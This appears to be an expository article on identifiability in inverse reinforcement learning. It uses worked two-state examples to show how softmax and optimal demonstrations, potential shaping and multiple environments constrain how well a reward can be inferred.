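# Computational and statistical identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning

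## The inverse problem and the resources that can limit it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour. It inverts ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer specifies a reward, a number that measures how good each outcome is, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell first formalised the inverse problem in 2000. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes uses that include teaching a remote-controlled helicopter manoeuvres from a pilot's recorded flights and predicting taxi routes and pedestrian movements.

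Economists have studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, often to predict how people would respond to an untried tax or regulation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find the same two difficulties in each. Many different rewards can explain the same choices, and working out which choices a given reward implies can take an impractical amount of computation. The two are easy to confuse because either can leave the observer with a wrong reward. A faster computer doesn't help if the data lack the information needed to identify the reward, and collecting more data may not help if they already contain it.

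How much a wrong reward matters depends on what it is used for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward the demonstrator never had is acceptable when the only goal is for a machine to copy a skill, as long as the reward helps with the copying, but not when the goal is to learn what a person prefers.

### States, rewards and policies

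Most work on IRL models the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, and the next state s′ follows with a probability that depends only on s and a. The agent receives a reward r(s, a). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. Everything except the reward (states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor) makes up the environment. The demonstrator is the agent whose behaviour is observed, and the observer is the person or algorithm trying to infer the reward.

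A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the same total when the agent begins by taking action a:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of V at the next state)

An action can be attractive because it gives a high immediate reward or because it leads to valuable states. The Q-function adds these two quantities, and the agent's choices depend on the sum. Most of the work in IRL is separating the immediate reward from the value of what follows.

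To get from choices back to Q, the observer needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule that turns a reward into a policy. The simplest is exact optimality: the demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q. A more forgiving rule is the softmax, under which every action has some positive probability and better actions have more:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) ÷ (the sum of exp(Q(s, b)/λ) over all actions b)

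The temperature λ sets how noisy the choices are. Near zero the agent almost always takes the best action; at high temperatures it chooses almost at random. Papers differ on which Q goes into the formula. Boltzmann-rational models use the ordinary optimal Q. Entropy-regularised models give the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, so V and Q include the bonuses still to come, and the value of a state becomes

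V(s) = λ × log(the sum of exp(Q(s, b)/λ) over all actions b)

Economists derive this entropy-regularised softmax by assuming that the agent always takes the best action given its payoffs, which include random shocks that the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with suitably scaled shocks the two accounts yield the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions). An observer therefore cannot tell from any number of trajectories whether the demonstrator randomises on purpose or responds to hidden shocks. This missing information is harmless because both accounts assign the demonstrator the same reward.

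### Hadamard's conditions

In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard defined a problem as well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes only slightly when the data change slightly. IRL can violate any of these conditions, and which ones it violates depends heavily on the behavioural model.

If the demonstrator is assumed to be exactly optimal, at least one solution always exists, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. That solution is uninformative. Under a softmax model, a solution may not exist, because the softmax gives every available action positive probability and so no finite reward fits a demonstrator who truly never takes one of them. In their analysis of misspecified models, Skalse and Abate rule this out by requiring that the observer's model be able to produce any policy the demonstrator might show.

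Uniqueness is the condition with the longest literature. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, note that under entropy regularisation each reward determines a unique policy, but a policy does not determine a unique reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for every choice of value function V, some reward produces the same policy. Belomestny and colleagues use a least-squares rule to pick one reward from this family, which they describe as choosing a representative. The rule gives the algorithm a single target, but that target is unique only by convention, and the demonstrator's own reward may be a different member of the family.

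Stability gets less attention than it deserves. A softmax observer works with logarithms of probabilities, which are very sensitive to errors when the probabilities are near zero. With two actions and a temperature of 1, estimating one action's probability as 51% when it is really 50% changes the inferred gap in Q by 0.04, while estimating it as 2% when it is really 1% changes the gap by 0.70. The same one-point error has about seventeen times the effect for an action the demonstrator avoids, and those actions also have the fewest records. Belomestny and colleagues estimate the policy first and then reconstruct the reward, so much of their analysis bounds how far errors in the policy spread into the reward.

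### Two senses of identifiability

Let P(r) be the distribution of the data that a demonstrator with reward r would generate, given an environment and a behavioural model. The reward is statistically identifiable, up to some equivalence relation, if P(r) = P(r′) holds only when r and r′ are equivalent. When this condition fails, at least two non-equivalent rewards produce the same data distribution. As Kang notes, no estimator can tell such rewards apart, so even infinite data and computing time would not help.

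That definition depends heavily on the choice of equivalence relation. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. If the rewards depend only on the state, one must be the other multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) over four states are equivalent, and Amin and Singh regard the difference as a matter of units, like dollars and cents. They reserve the term "experimental unidentifiability" for the more serious case in which behaviour in one environment fits rewards that would lead to different optimal policies in another.

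Under a softmax policy, the scale of the reward can affect behaviour. If the temperature is known, doubling every reward concentrates the policy more on the highest-value actions, so the data determine the scale. The scale is ambiguous if the temperature is unknown, because doubling both the temperature and the rewards leaves the policy unchanged. Claiming that a reward "is identifiable" therefore means little without specifying the behavioural model, the environment and the equivalence relation.

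To test whether data suffice for an intended use, such as computing an optimal policy, Skalse and Abate treat the data source as a function of the reward and group together all rewards that yield the same data. The data suffice exactly when all the rewards in each group give the same answer for that use. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) concludes that finding the one true reward is often unnecessary, because every reward consistent with the data would lead to the same decision.

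Computational identifiability appears to have no standard definition in IRL, but a working one can be built from concepts in learning theory. A reward is computationally identifiable if some polynomial-time algorithm, given a description of the environment and enough demonstrations, finds a reward within a chosen error of the statistically identified class, with a chosen probability. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which here includes the length of the description and the accuracy and confidence required.

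An algorithm has to read its data, so a polynomial limit on its running time also limits it to polynomially many demonstrations. The converse can fail, because a modest dataset may determine the reward even when every algorithm that could recover it would take infeasibly long. Learning theorists call this a computational-statistical gap.

The phrase "computational identifiability" has a different meaning in causal inference. In *Computational Identifiability*, Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026) fix a prior distribution over causal models, a set of candidate estimators, a sample size and an error tolerance. They call a quantity identifiable if a finite search finds an estimator that meets the tolerance with the required probability. Their definition does not require polynomial time, and a larger search may find such an estimator when a smaller one does not.

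### Demonstrations, interactions and computing time

An observer can have too few demonstrations, too few interactions with the environment, or too little computing time. Papers often conflate these limits. The term "sample-efficient" often causes the confusion, because a sample may be a record of the demonstrator's behavior or a call to a simulator.

Of the three resources, only demonstrations provide information about the demonstrator's choices. Theorists sometimes assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including the exact probability of each action in every state, and sometimes that the observer sees only trajectories. Amin and Singh distinguish these settings and consider the second more realistic. An observer who sees only trajectories has to estimate the policy, for instance by counting how often the demonstrator took each action in each state, and learns nothing directly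 about states the demonstrator never entered.

An interaction is a trial in which the observer, or a simulator, takes an action and records the next state. Interactions help the observer estimate the transition probabilities but don't reveal the expert's preferences. They can still be indispensable, because the observer has to subtract the discounted value of the next state from Q to get the reward, so an error in the transition probabilities becomes an error in the reward. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) treats the two kinds of data as separate resources. It assumes a finite set of expert traces and a "generative-model oracle", which returns a sampled next state for any state and action the observer chooses. The paper also lists three separate obstacles: many cost functions fit the same task, the exact optimisation problem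 has infinitely many dimensions, and the expert's policy and the transition law are often not fully known.

Inverse reinforcement learning spends most of its computing time in a loop. In the template Arora and Doshi draw from the literature, the algorithm guesses a reward, solves the decision process for that guess, compares the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations, adjusts the guess and repeats. Each pass includes a full reinforcement learning problem. For a table of |S| states and |A| actions, Rawat and Rust report that one sweep of the simplest solution method takes on the order of |A| × |S|² operations. One round of policy iteration takes on the order of |S|³, but far fewer rounds are needed.

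An algorithm can need few demonstrations but a lot of computation. Arora and Doshi give the example of Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship methods, which represent the reward as a weighted sum of features. The number of demonstrations these methods need depends on the number of features, not the number of states. But each round computes an optimal policy, which takes more computation as the number of states grows.

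### Diagnosing a failure

An IRL program can return the wrong reward because the algorithm is poor, the computation is intractable, or the necessary information is absent. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines these three possibilities in imitation learning, which aims to copy behaviour without inferring a reward. The same analysis applies to IRL without much change.

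Errors caused by a poor algorithm can be mistaken for a lack of information in the data. Kang gives an example involving methods that fit Q by comparing its value at one step with an estimate built from the single next state in the record, then averaging the squared differences. This average contains an unwanted extra term, γ² times the variance of the next state's value. Because that term depends on Q, the fit converges to the wrong Q when transitions are random, and more data of the same kind will not correct it. Kang derives a correction that removes the extra term without changing the data, so the error can level off even when the data are not exhausted.

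Missing information is the simplest limit to prove, because it is enough to show two non-equivalent rewards that produce the same data distribution. Overcoming it requires a new kind of data or an added assumption. Intractability is much harder to prove, because the claim covers every possible algorithm, including those not yet invented, so failed attempts don't establish it. Theorists usually argue by reduction, showing that a fast solution would also solve another problem they believe to be hard.

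Experiments can hint at whether data or computation is the limit. If the error falls when the same program runs for longer on the same data, the data already contained at least some of the information needed. On a very small problem, the observer can also try every candidate reward. If several inequivalent rewards fit equally well, the ambiguity is not due to slow computation.

### Why the size of the input matters

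Arora and Doshi observe that the time to solve a Markov decision process is polynomial in the size of its parameters. That size grows with the number of states, which is exponential in the number of variables that describe a state, so the solution time can also be exponential in the number of variables.

A machine with 20 on-off switches has 2²⁰ states, a little over a million, but a page of rules might be enough to describe how it works. With two actions and without shortcuts, one sweep of the simplest method takes about two trillion operations. Adding ten more switches adds a few lines to the rules but multiplies the number of operations per sweep by about a million. The algorithm's running time is therefore polynomial in the size of a table of states but exponential in the length of the rules. The reward has to be compact too, because no algorithm can write out a billion separate numbers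 in time polynomial in the length of a one-page description. This is one reason to express rewards through a short list of features.

The discount factor causes a similar but smaller difficulty. Value iteration, the simplest method, multiplies its guaranteed error by γ on each sweep. Cutting that error a thousandfold takes 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 688 at 0.99 and 6,905 at 0.999, so each extra 9 in γ adds one digit to the input but multiplies the work by about ten. Policy iteration largely avoids this growth, so the difficulty is due to the method rather than the problem itself.

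Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 result by Chow and Tsitsiklis that, with continuous variables, the number of operations any algorithm needs to approximate V grows exponentially in the worst case with the number of state and action variables. But this theorem is about the forward problem. An observer who watches a competent demonstrator already has part of the answer and may not need to compute it again, so the hardness of IRL does not follow from the hardness of planning and needs a separate proof.

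### A two-state example

A very small environment is enough to make most of these distinctions concrete. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which do what their names suggest with certainty. The discount factor is 0.9. The demonstrator follows an entropy-regularised softmax policy with temperature 1, and chooses as follows:

| State | Probability of "stay" | Probability of "switch" |
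|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Whatever the current state, the next one is B with probability 0.8, so over a long record the demonstrator spends about four fifths of the time there. It is tempting to say that the demonstrator likes B. The softmax formula makes the evidence for that exact. In each state the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities equals the difference between the two Q-values, and log(0.8/0.2) is about 1.386. Writing out Q gives one equation per state:

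At A: [r(A, switch) + 0.9 V(B)] − [r(A, stay) + 0.9 V(A)] = 1.386

At B: [r(B, stay) + 0.9 V(B)] − [r(B, switch) + 0.9 V(A)] = 1.386

There are four unknown rewards and two equations. The V terms add no constraints, because the rewards determine V. An observer who assumed exact optimality would learn even less from the same behaviour. An optimal agent mixes two actions only when they are equally good, so the observer could infer from the figures 0.8 and 0.2 only that the two actions tie in each state.

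A finite record also makes the right-hand sides of the equations uncertain. In 1,000 steps the demonstrator visits A about 200 times, so the estimate of its switching probability there has a standard error of about 0.03, which translates to a standard error of about 0.18 in the figure of 1.386. Observing the demonstrator for longer shrinks that error towards zero but does not add a third equation. Computing time is not a limit here, because there are only two states and two actions.

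## Proofs that assume unlimited data from one environment

The main identifiability theorems assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's exact policy and the exact transition probabilities. Any remaining ambiguity, such as having only two equations to determine four rewards in the two-state example, is therefore due to missing information.

Assuming unlimited data is a fair idealisation of a very long record from a softmax demonstrator. Cao and colleagues point out that the observed frequencies of actions and next states converge to the true probabilities if every state and action keeps recurring. A softmax demonstrator takes every action with positive probability, so this happens when some sequence of actions connects any state to any other. An exactly optimal demonstrator may avoid some states forever, and then even an endless record leaves gaps in the policy.

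### Exactly optimal demonstrators

Ng and Russell's founding paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterises every reward that makes a given policy optimal. Their theorem covers rewards that depend only on the state, so the reward is a column R with one number per state. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes action a everywhere, and P_π the matrix when it follows the demonstrator's policy. Following the policy forever is worth

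V = R + γP_π V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. Taking action a once and then going back to the policy is worth R + γP_a V. The policy is optimal exactly when no such one-step deviation gains anything in any state, that is, when R + γP_π V ≥ R + γP_a V. The R terms cancel, and so does γ. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's inequality, which must hold in every state and for every action a:

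(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The observer knows both matrices, so this is a list of linear constraints on R. Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, satisfies these constraints for every policy and environment. Every state then has the same value, so no action leads anywhere better and the left-hand side is zero.

In the two-state environment, the constraints can require very little. Suppose the demonstrator always switches in A and always stays in B. Then V(B) − V(A) = R(B) − R(A), and the system of inequalities reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). The reward pairs (R(A), R(B)) = (0, 1), (0, 1000), (−5, −4) and (7, 7) all satisfy this condition.

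Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. To address it, they used linear programming to choose a reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. This heuristic adds no information about the demonstrator. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, use the term "feasible set" for the rewards that explain the behaviour, and still describe IRL as inherently ill-posed.

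The feasible set grows if rewards may depend on the action as well as the state. Cao and colleagues mention a reward that is positive for each action the demonstrator was observed to take and zero for any other. If the positive value is the same in every state, any deterministic policy is optimal under the reward built from it, whatever the environment, because the policy earns the largest possible reward at every step. For a chess player, such a reward would attribute the moves to a desire to make exactly those moves.

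### Softmax demonstrators

A softmax demonstrator, who sometimes errs, is more informative than one who always acts optimally. Optimal behaviour reveals only which action is best, so it gives inequalities between action values. The frequency of a softmax demonstrator's mistakes also reveals how much worse the other actions are, which turns these inequalities into equations.

Under the entropy-regularised softmax, the probability of an action is exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

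λ log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

where E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state. Solving for the reward, and writing v for the value function because the observer does not know it, produces the formula in Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ E[v(s′)] + v(s)

Every reward that fits the policy must have this form for some v. More surprisingly, the converse also holds, so any function v gives a reward with v as its true value function and π as its optimal policy.

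To check this, suppose the values are v. Then Q(s, a) equals λ log π(a | s) + v(s). The value of a state is λ times the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)/λ) over actions. Because the action probabilities sum to 1, that sum is exp(v(s)/λ), so the value is v(s), as supposed. Cao and colleagues rule out a second solution by taking the difference between any other solution and v, and showing that its largest value over all states, M, satisfies M ≤ γM. Since γ is below 1, M cannot be positive. The same argument shows that the smallest difference cannot be negative, so the two solutions are equal.

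With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The policy provides k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n dimensions of the reward remain undetermined, one per state. In an environment with 100 states and 10 actions, the policy fixes 900 of the 1,000 dimensions and leaves 100 undetermined. One of the 100 is harmless, since raising v by a constant c in every state just raises every reward by (1 − γ)c. The other 99 can change what the demonstrator appears to want.

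A slightly altered version of the same formula describes an exactly optimal demonstrator. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, gives a result that amounts to replacing λ log π(a | s) with zero for every optimal action and with any negative number for every other action. The observer doesn't know those negative numbers, so both v and the penalty for each action the demonstrator avoids are undetermined.

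Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding result for general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, in tasks of fixed length. The trajectories determine the reward up to the same kind of transformation, plus arbitrary changes at state-action pairs that the demonstrator reaches with probability zero. They also show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the only remaining ambiguity comes from combinations of features that reproduce such a transformation, and these combinations do not depend on the true weights.

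### Three rewards for one policy

In the two-state example, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the observer can set v(A) to zero and try different values of v(B). Each column below is a complete reward, and all three produce the same probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2.

| Immediate reward | v(B) = 0 | v(B) = 10 | v(B) = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, switch | −0.223 | −9.223 | 8.777 |
| A, stay | −1.609 | −1.609 | −1.609 |
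| B, stay | −0.223 | 0.777 | −1.223 |
| B, switch | −1.609 | 8.391 | −11.609 |

When v(B) = 0, the rewards are the logarithms of the action probabilities. This demonstrator is indifferent between the two states but gets more reward for switching in A and for staying in B.

When v(B) = 10, the ranking of immediate rewards reverses in both states. In A, switching has a reward of −9.223 and staying has a reward of −1.609, but the demonstrator usually switches because B has such a high value. In B, leaving has a reward of 8.391, far more than staying, but the demonstrator usually stays because returning to B would bring a large negative reward. Both rankings reverse once v(B) exceeds 1.54.

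The last column shows that a demonstrator can spend four fifths of the time in B without liking it there. Being in B is worth 10 less than being in A, but the demonstrator goes to B because the move carries a reward of 8.777, and stays because leaving carries a penalty of 11.609.

The v(B) = 0 column generalizes. Setting v to zero everywhere always gives a valid reward, λ log π(a | s), so every softmax policy can be the policy of an agent that ignores future rewards. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy IRL methods tacitly assume such an agent. In the form they discuss, these methods treat the probability of an action as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward and omit the value of what follows.

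### Potential shaping

A function similar to the free function v appeared earlier in work on ordinary reinforcement learning. Designers often add bonuses for progress so that an agent learns faster, but a poorly chosen bonus can ruin the agent's behaviour. If an agent gets a bonus for entering a promising state and no penalty for leaving it, it may maximise its reward by entering and leaving forever. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced well-known bugs of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular form.

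The safe form starts from any function Φ of the state, called the potential. For each move from s to s′ the designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Over a whole trajectory, with discounting, the additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …

Each term cancels against a later one, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The starting state is fixed before the agent acts, so the bonus cannot favour one plan over another, and optimal policies stay optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, can make the agent suboptimal.

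Two rewards from Cao and colleagues' family differ by potential shaping, with potential v₁ − v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are their value functions. Moving from the v(B) = 0 column to the v(B) = 10 column means using a potential of 0 in A and −10 in B. This subtracts 9 from the reward for going from A to B, adds 1 for staying in B and adds 10 for leaving it. Kang gives a short proof that shaping doesn't change softmax behaviour. Shaping shifts Q by the same amount for every action in a given state, and a common shift cancels in the softmax formula. Kang also states that, in a fixed environment, two rewards produce the same entropy-regularised policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping.

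Shaping that has no effect on behaviour in one environment can change the behaviour a reward predicts in another. Ng and colleagues attach the bonus to the actual move from s to s′, and in that form it leaves optimal behaviour unchanged under any transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues' rewards depend only on the state and the action, so the bonus in them is an average over next states, computed with the old transition probabilities. If those probabilities change, the average is wrong. Suppose "switch" starts to fail half the time, leaving the demonstrator in place. The v(B) = 0 and v(B) = 10 tables, which were indistinguishable in the original environment, now give different predictions. Under the first, the demonstrator still chooses to switch in A 80% of the time, but under the second the figure is 64%.

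### The earlier result in economics

Kang credits the equivalence to Cao and colleagues and to Magnac and Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), published nearly twenty years earlier. Magnac and Thesmar credit Rust (1994) with the general finding that these models are not identified. They aimed to work out the exact degree of this lack of identification.

In their model, an agent chooses among K alternatives in each of two periods. Each alternative's payoff is a utility that depends on the observable state, plus a random shock that only the agent sees. They single out one alternative as a reference and show that, to recover the utilities of the others from the choice probabilities, an economist must assume the discount factor, the probability distribution of the shocks, and the agent's preferences for the reference alternative now and in the next period. Under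 these assumptions, exactly one set of utilities for the other alternatives fits the data, but different assumptions lead to another set that fits equally well.

The reference alternative contributes one unknown utility per state in the current period, as many unknowns as Cao and colleagues obtain with v. The older theorem is more general in one respect, because it also treats the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks as unknown. The softmax assumes one of many possible shock distributions. If the difference between the two shocks followed a standard normal distribution instead, choice probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would imply a value gap of 0.84 rather than 1.386, although part of that difference is only a change of units.

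An unknown discount factor is a bigger obstacle to identification. Magnac and Thesmar recall a proof by Manski (1993) that for every dynamic model of this kind, a static model with a discount factor of zero predicts the same choices. The v(B) = 0 column is an example. Future values are zero there, so the discount factor has no effect and could be any number. Behaviour in a single environment therefore cannot establish that the demonstrator looks ahead at all.

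Magnac and Thesmar show that, given the discount factor and the shock distribution, the data still determine the difference in value between two plans. In the first, the agent takes some alternative now, takes the reference alternative next, and acts optimally afterwards. In the second, the agent takes the reference alternative both now and next, and then acts optimally. In the two-state example, with "stay" as the reference and A as the starting state, the difference is 2.63 under all three rewards in the table. The observer can compare complete plans that begin in the same state, but cannot divide a plan's value among its steps or compare a plan that starts in A with one that starts in B.

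### Ambiguity that more experiments could remove

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity for exactly optimal agents whose rewards depend on the state. Representational unidentifiability is only a matter of notation, and includes changes in the reward's units and the constant reward that fits any behaviour. Experimental unidentifiability involves differences between rewards that behaviour in another environment could reveal.

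To remove the notational part, they shift and rescale each reward so that the lowest state has 0 and the highest has 1. In the deterministic two-state case, every non-constant reward with R(B) ≥ R(A) becomes (0, 1), so one experiment is enough to identify a reward of that type up to shift and scale.

This no longer holds with three states. Suppose the agent can move from any state to A, B or C, and always goes to C. The observer learns that C has the highest reward, but not how A and B compare. In standard form the reward could be (0, 0.9, 1), (0.9, 0, 1) or anything in between. The ambiguity is experimental, because an environment where C is unreachable would force the agent to choose between A and B.

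No number of experiments can rule out a constant reward, because an agent that is indifferent to everything may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with strong preferences. Amin and Singh conclude that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifference would have to misclassify some agents that do have preferences. Their definition of success therefore requires the right answer only when the true reward is not constant, and accepts any output otherwise. Assuming that the demonstrator has preferences is reasonable when studying people or animals, who are rarely indifferent to everything, but the behaviour itself does not support that assumption.

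Amin and Singh's split does not carry over directly to softmax demonstrators with rewards for actions, because their behaviour determines the reward's scale if the temperature is known. Potential shaping is also hard to classify. If the shaping term is defined on individual transitions, it is close to a change of notation, at least for optimal behaviour with a fixed discount factor. If it is stored in a table of states and actions, it can alter predictions when the environment changes, which makes it experimental in Amin and Singh's sense.

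### What the observer wants the reward for

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* judges whether ambiguity in a reward is harmful by how the reward will be used. If the observer wants a machine that does the demonstrator's task without the errors, any of the three rewards in the table will work, since the best policy for each is to switch in A and stay in B. The ambiguity matters if the observer wants to know how much the demonstrator would gain by starting in B rather than A, because the three rewards give gains of 0, 10 and −10. It also matters for predicting one last choice in A, after which nothing follows. The predicted probability that the demonstrator switches is 80% when v(B) = 0, 0.05% when v(B) = 10, and 99.997% when v(B) = −10.

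The first of these results holds generally. Softmax demonstrations determine the reward up to potential shaping, which preserves optimal policies, so they are enough to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. But demonstrations from an exactly optimal agent are not enough to predict how a softmax agent with the same reward would behave, because they do not show how bad the avoided actions are. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues partially order many kinds of data and uses by whether one provides enough information for another. They find that most data sources, despite their ambiguity, are enough to compute an optimal policy in an unchanged environment.

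Ambiguity about the reward matters more when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate allow rewards to depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, which adds another source of ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 10 and 0 for the outcomes have the same average as rewards of −1,000 and 1,010, so the demonstrator behaves identically under both. If the first outcome becomes 90% likely, the averages are 9 and −799. Their theorem on transfer generalizes this example by showing that wherever the transition probabilities change, the original data are compatible with any expected reward. They note that earlier analyses missed this because they let rewards depend only on the state or on the state and action.

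That result is a worst case and depends on letting the reward vary freely with the next state. It would not apply to an observer with good reason to think that the reward depends only on the action taken, though that reason has to come from something other than the demonstrations.

Different data can remove the ambiguity entirely. The same paper considers noisy comparisons between short pieces of behaviour, in which the probability that a person prefers each piece is given by a softmax over their total rewards. With unlimited comparisons, including comparisons with making no move at all, the observer recovers the exact reward of every possible move. In the two-state example, repeatedly comparing a single switch from A with making no move would very quickly distinguish a reward of −0.223 from one of −9.223.

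### Finite data and running time

The theorems' non-identifiability results apply to every real observer, since 50 trajectories cannot separate rewards that unlimited data cannot. But a proof that unlimited data determine the reward up to potential shaping does not show whether 50 trajectories, or 50 million, would come close to doing so. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work and leave the information content of finite datasets to later research.

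The theorems also don't cover computing time. Given a table of the policy and the transition probabilities, Cao and colleagues' formula makes IRL almost trivial. The observer picks any v and computes each reward from one logarithm and one average, without searching or solving the forward problem. This takes on the order of |A| × |S|² operations in total, but that count leaves out the work of filling in the table. For the machine with 20 switches, the table would have more than a million rows, and the theorem holds whether or not anyone could fill them in.

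Two methods can identify the same rewards from unlimited data but differ in computational difficulty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare two ways of fitting a reward to softmax demonstrations. Maximum likelihood chooses the reward that makes the observed actions most probable. The min-max method chooses the reward under which the demonstrator's record comes closest to the best achievable score, counting the entropy bonus. With unlimited data the two methods have the same solutions, so any theorem about what the demonstrations identify applies to both. On a finite record with random transitions they differ. The min-max problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false optimum, and efficient algorithms exist if the observer has a suitable routine for the forward problem. The likelihood problem is not convex in general, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider it unclear whether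 any efficient algorithm can solve it.

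## Extra environments, extra assumptions and tests of identifiability

Softmax demonstrations from one environment determine the reward only up to one free number per state, however many the observer sees. The observer can remove this ambiguity by watching an agent with the same reward in another environment, or by making assumptions about the reward. *On the Partial Identifiability in ReL* (2025), where "ReL" means reward learning, groups work on extra environments with feedback that makes the feasible set of rewards small.

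### A second discount factor or environment

Suppose two demonstrators have the same reward but different discount factors, or face different transition probabilities. Each one's behaviour is consistent with a set of rewards, and the true reward must belong to both sets. If the rewards common to both sets differ only by a constant, the observer has learned everything that behaviour can reveal, because adding a constant to every reward never changes a policy.

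Cao and colleagues call such a pair of environments value-distinguishing. Formally, let w and w̃ be functions of the state, γ and γ̃ the two discount factors, and E and Ẽ the expectations under the two sets of transition probabilities. The pair is value-distinguishing if

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. Each side of the equation is a change to the reward that has no effect on one demonstrator's policy. The condition therefore rules out any change, other than a constant, that both demonstrators would fail to reveal.

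In the two-state example, the rewards with v(B) = 0, 10 and −10 all predict that a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 will choose the action leading to B 80% of the time. For a demonstrator with another discount factor γ, the logarithm of the odds of choosing that action is

1.386 − (0.9 − γ) × v(B)

At γ = 0.5, the three rewards predict 80%, 6.8% and 99.5%. A few dozen choices by a less patient demonstrator would separate them.

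Cao and colleagues ran a similar comparison by computer, with 10 states, 5 actions and randomly generated rewards. They gave a fitting program the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95 and started it from six random points. It matched the policy closely each time but got the reward wrong. When they added the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the program recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large. Since the program had already fitted the exact policy in the first test, its failure there was due to missing information.

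### A rank test for two demonstrators

The value-distinguishing condition is awkward to check directly because it covers every possible pair of functions. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) turns it into a calculation on a single matrix.

They write the shared reward twice, once in terms of each demonstrator's policy and value function, and set the two expressions equal. This gives one linear equation for each state and action. The unknowns are the value functions V₁ and V₂, with |S| entries each. For each action a, the coefficients are I − γ₁T¹ₐ for the first demonstrator and I − γ₂T²ₐ for the second, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ are the demonstrators' transition matrices under that action. (The second block should have a minus sign, but this doesn't affect the rank.) Stacking the blocks for all the actions gives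 a matrix with |A| × |S| rows and 2|S| columns.

Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank is the number of independent constraints the matrix imposes. It can never reach 2|S|, because adding a constant to the reward shifts both value functions without changing either policy.

For the two-state example with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the matrix is:

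| State and action | V₁(A) | V₁(B) | V₂(A) | V₂(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, switch | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B, stay | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, switch | −0.9 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying the columns by 10, 10, −2 and −2 and adding them gives zero in every row. This combination corresponds to the unavoidable constant, because raising every reward by 1 raises all values by 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and by 2 at 0.5. Only multiples of this combination give zero, so the rank is 3. That equals 2 × 2 − 1, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

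If both demonstrators have a discount factor of 0.9, the right half of the matrix is a copy of the left half and the rank falls to 2. The second demonstrator's choices help the observer estimate the policy more accurately but do not narrow the family of rewards.

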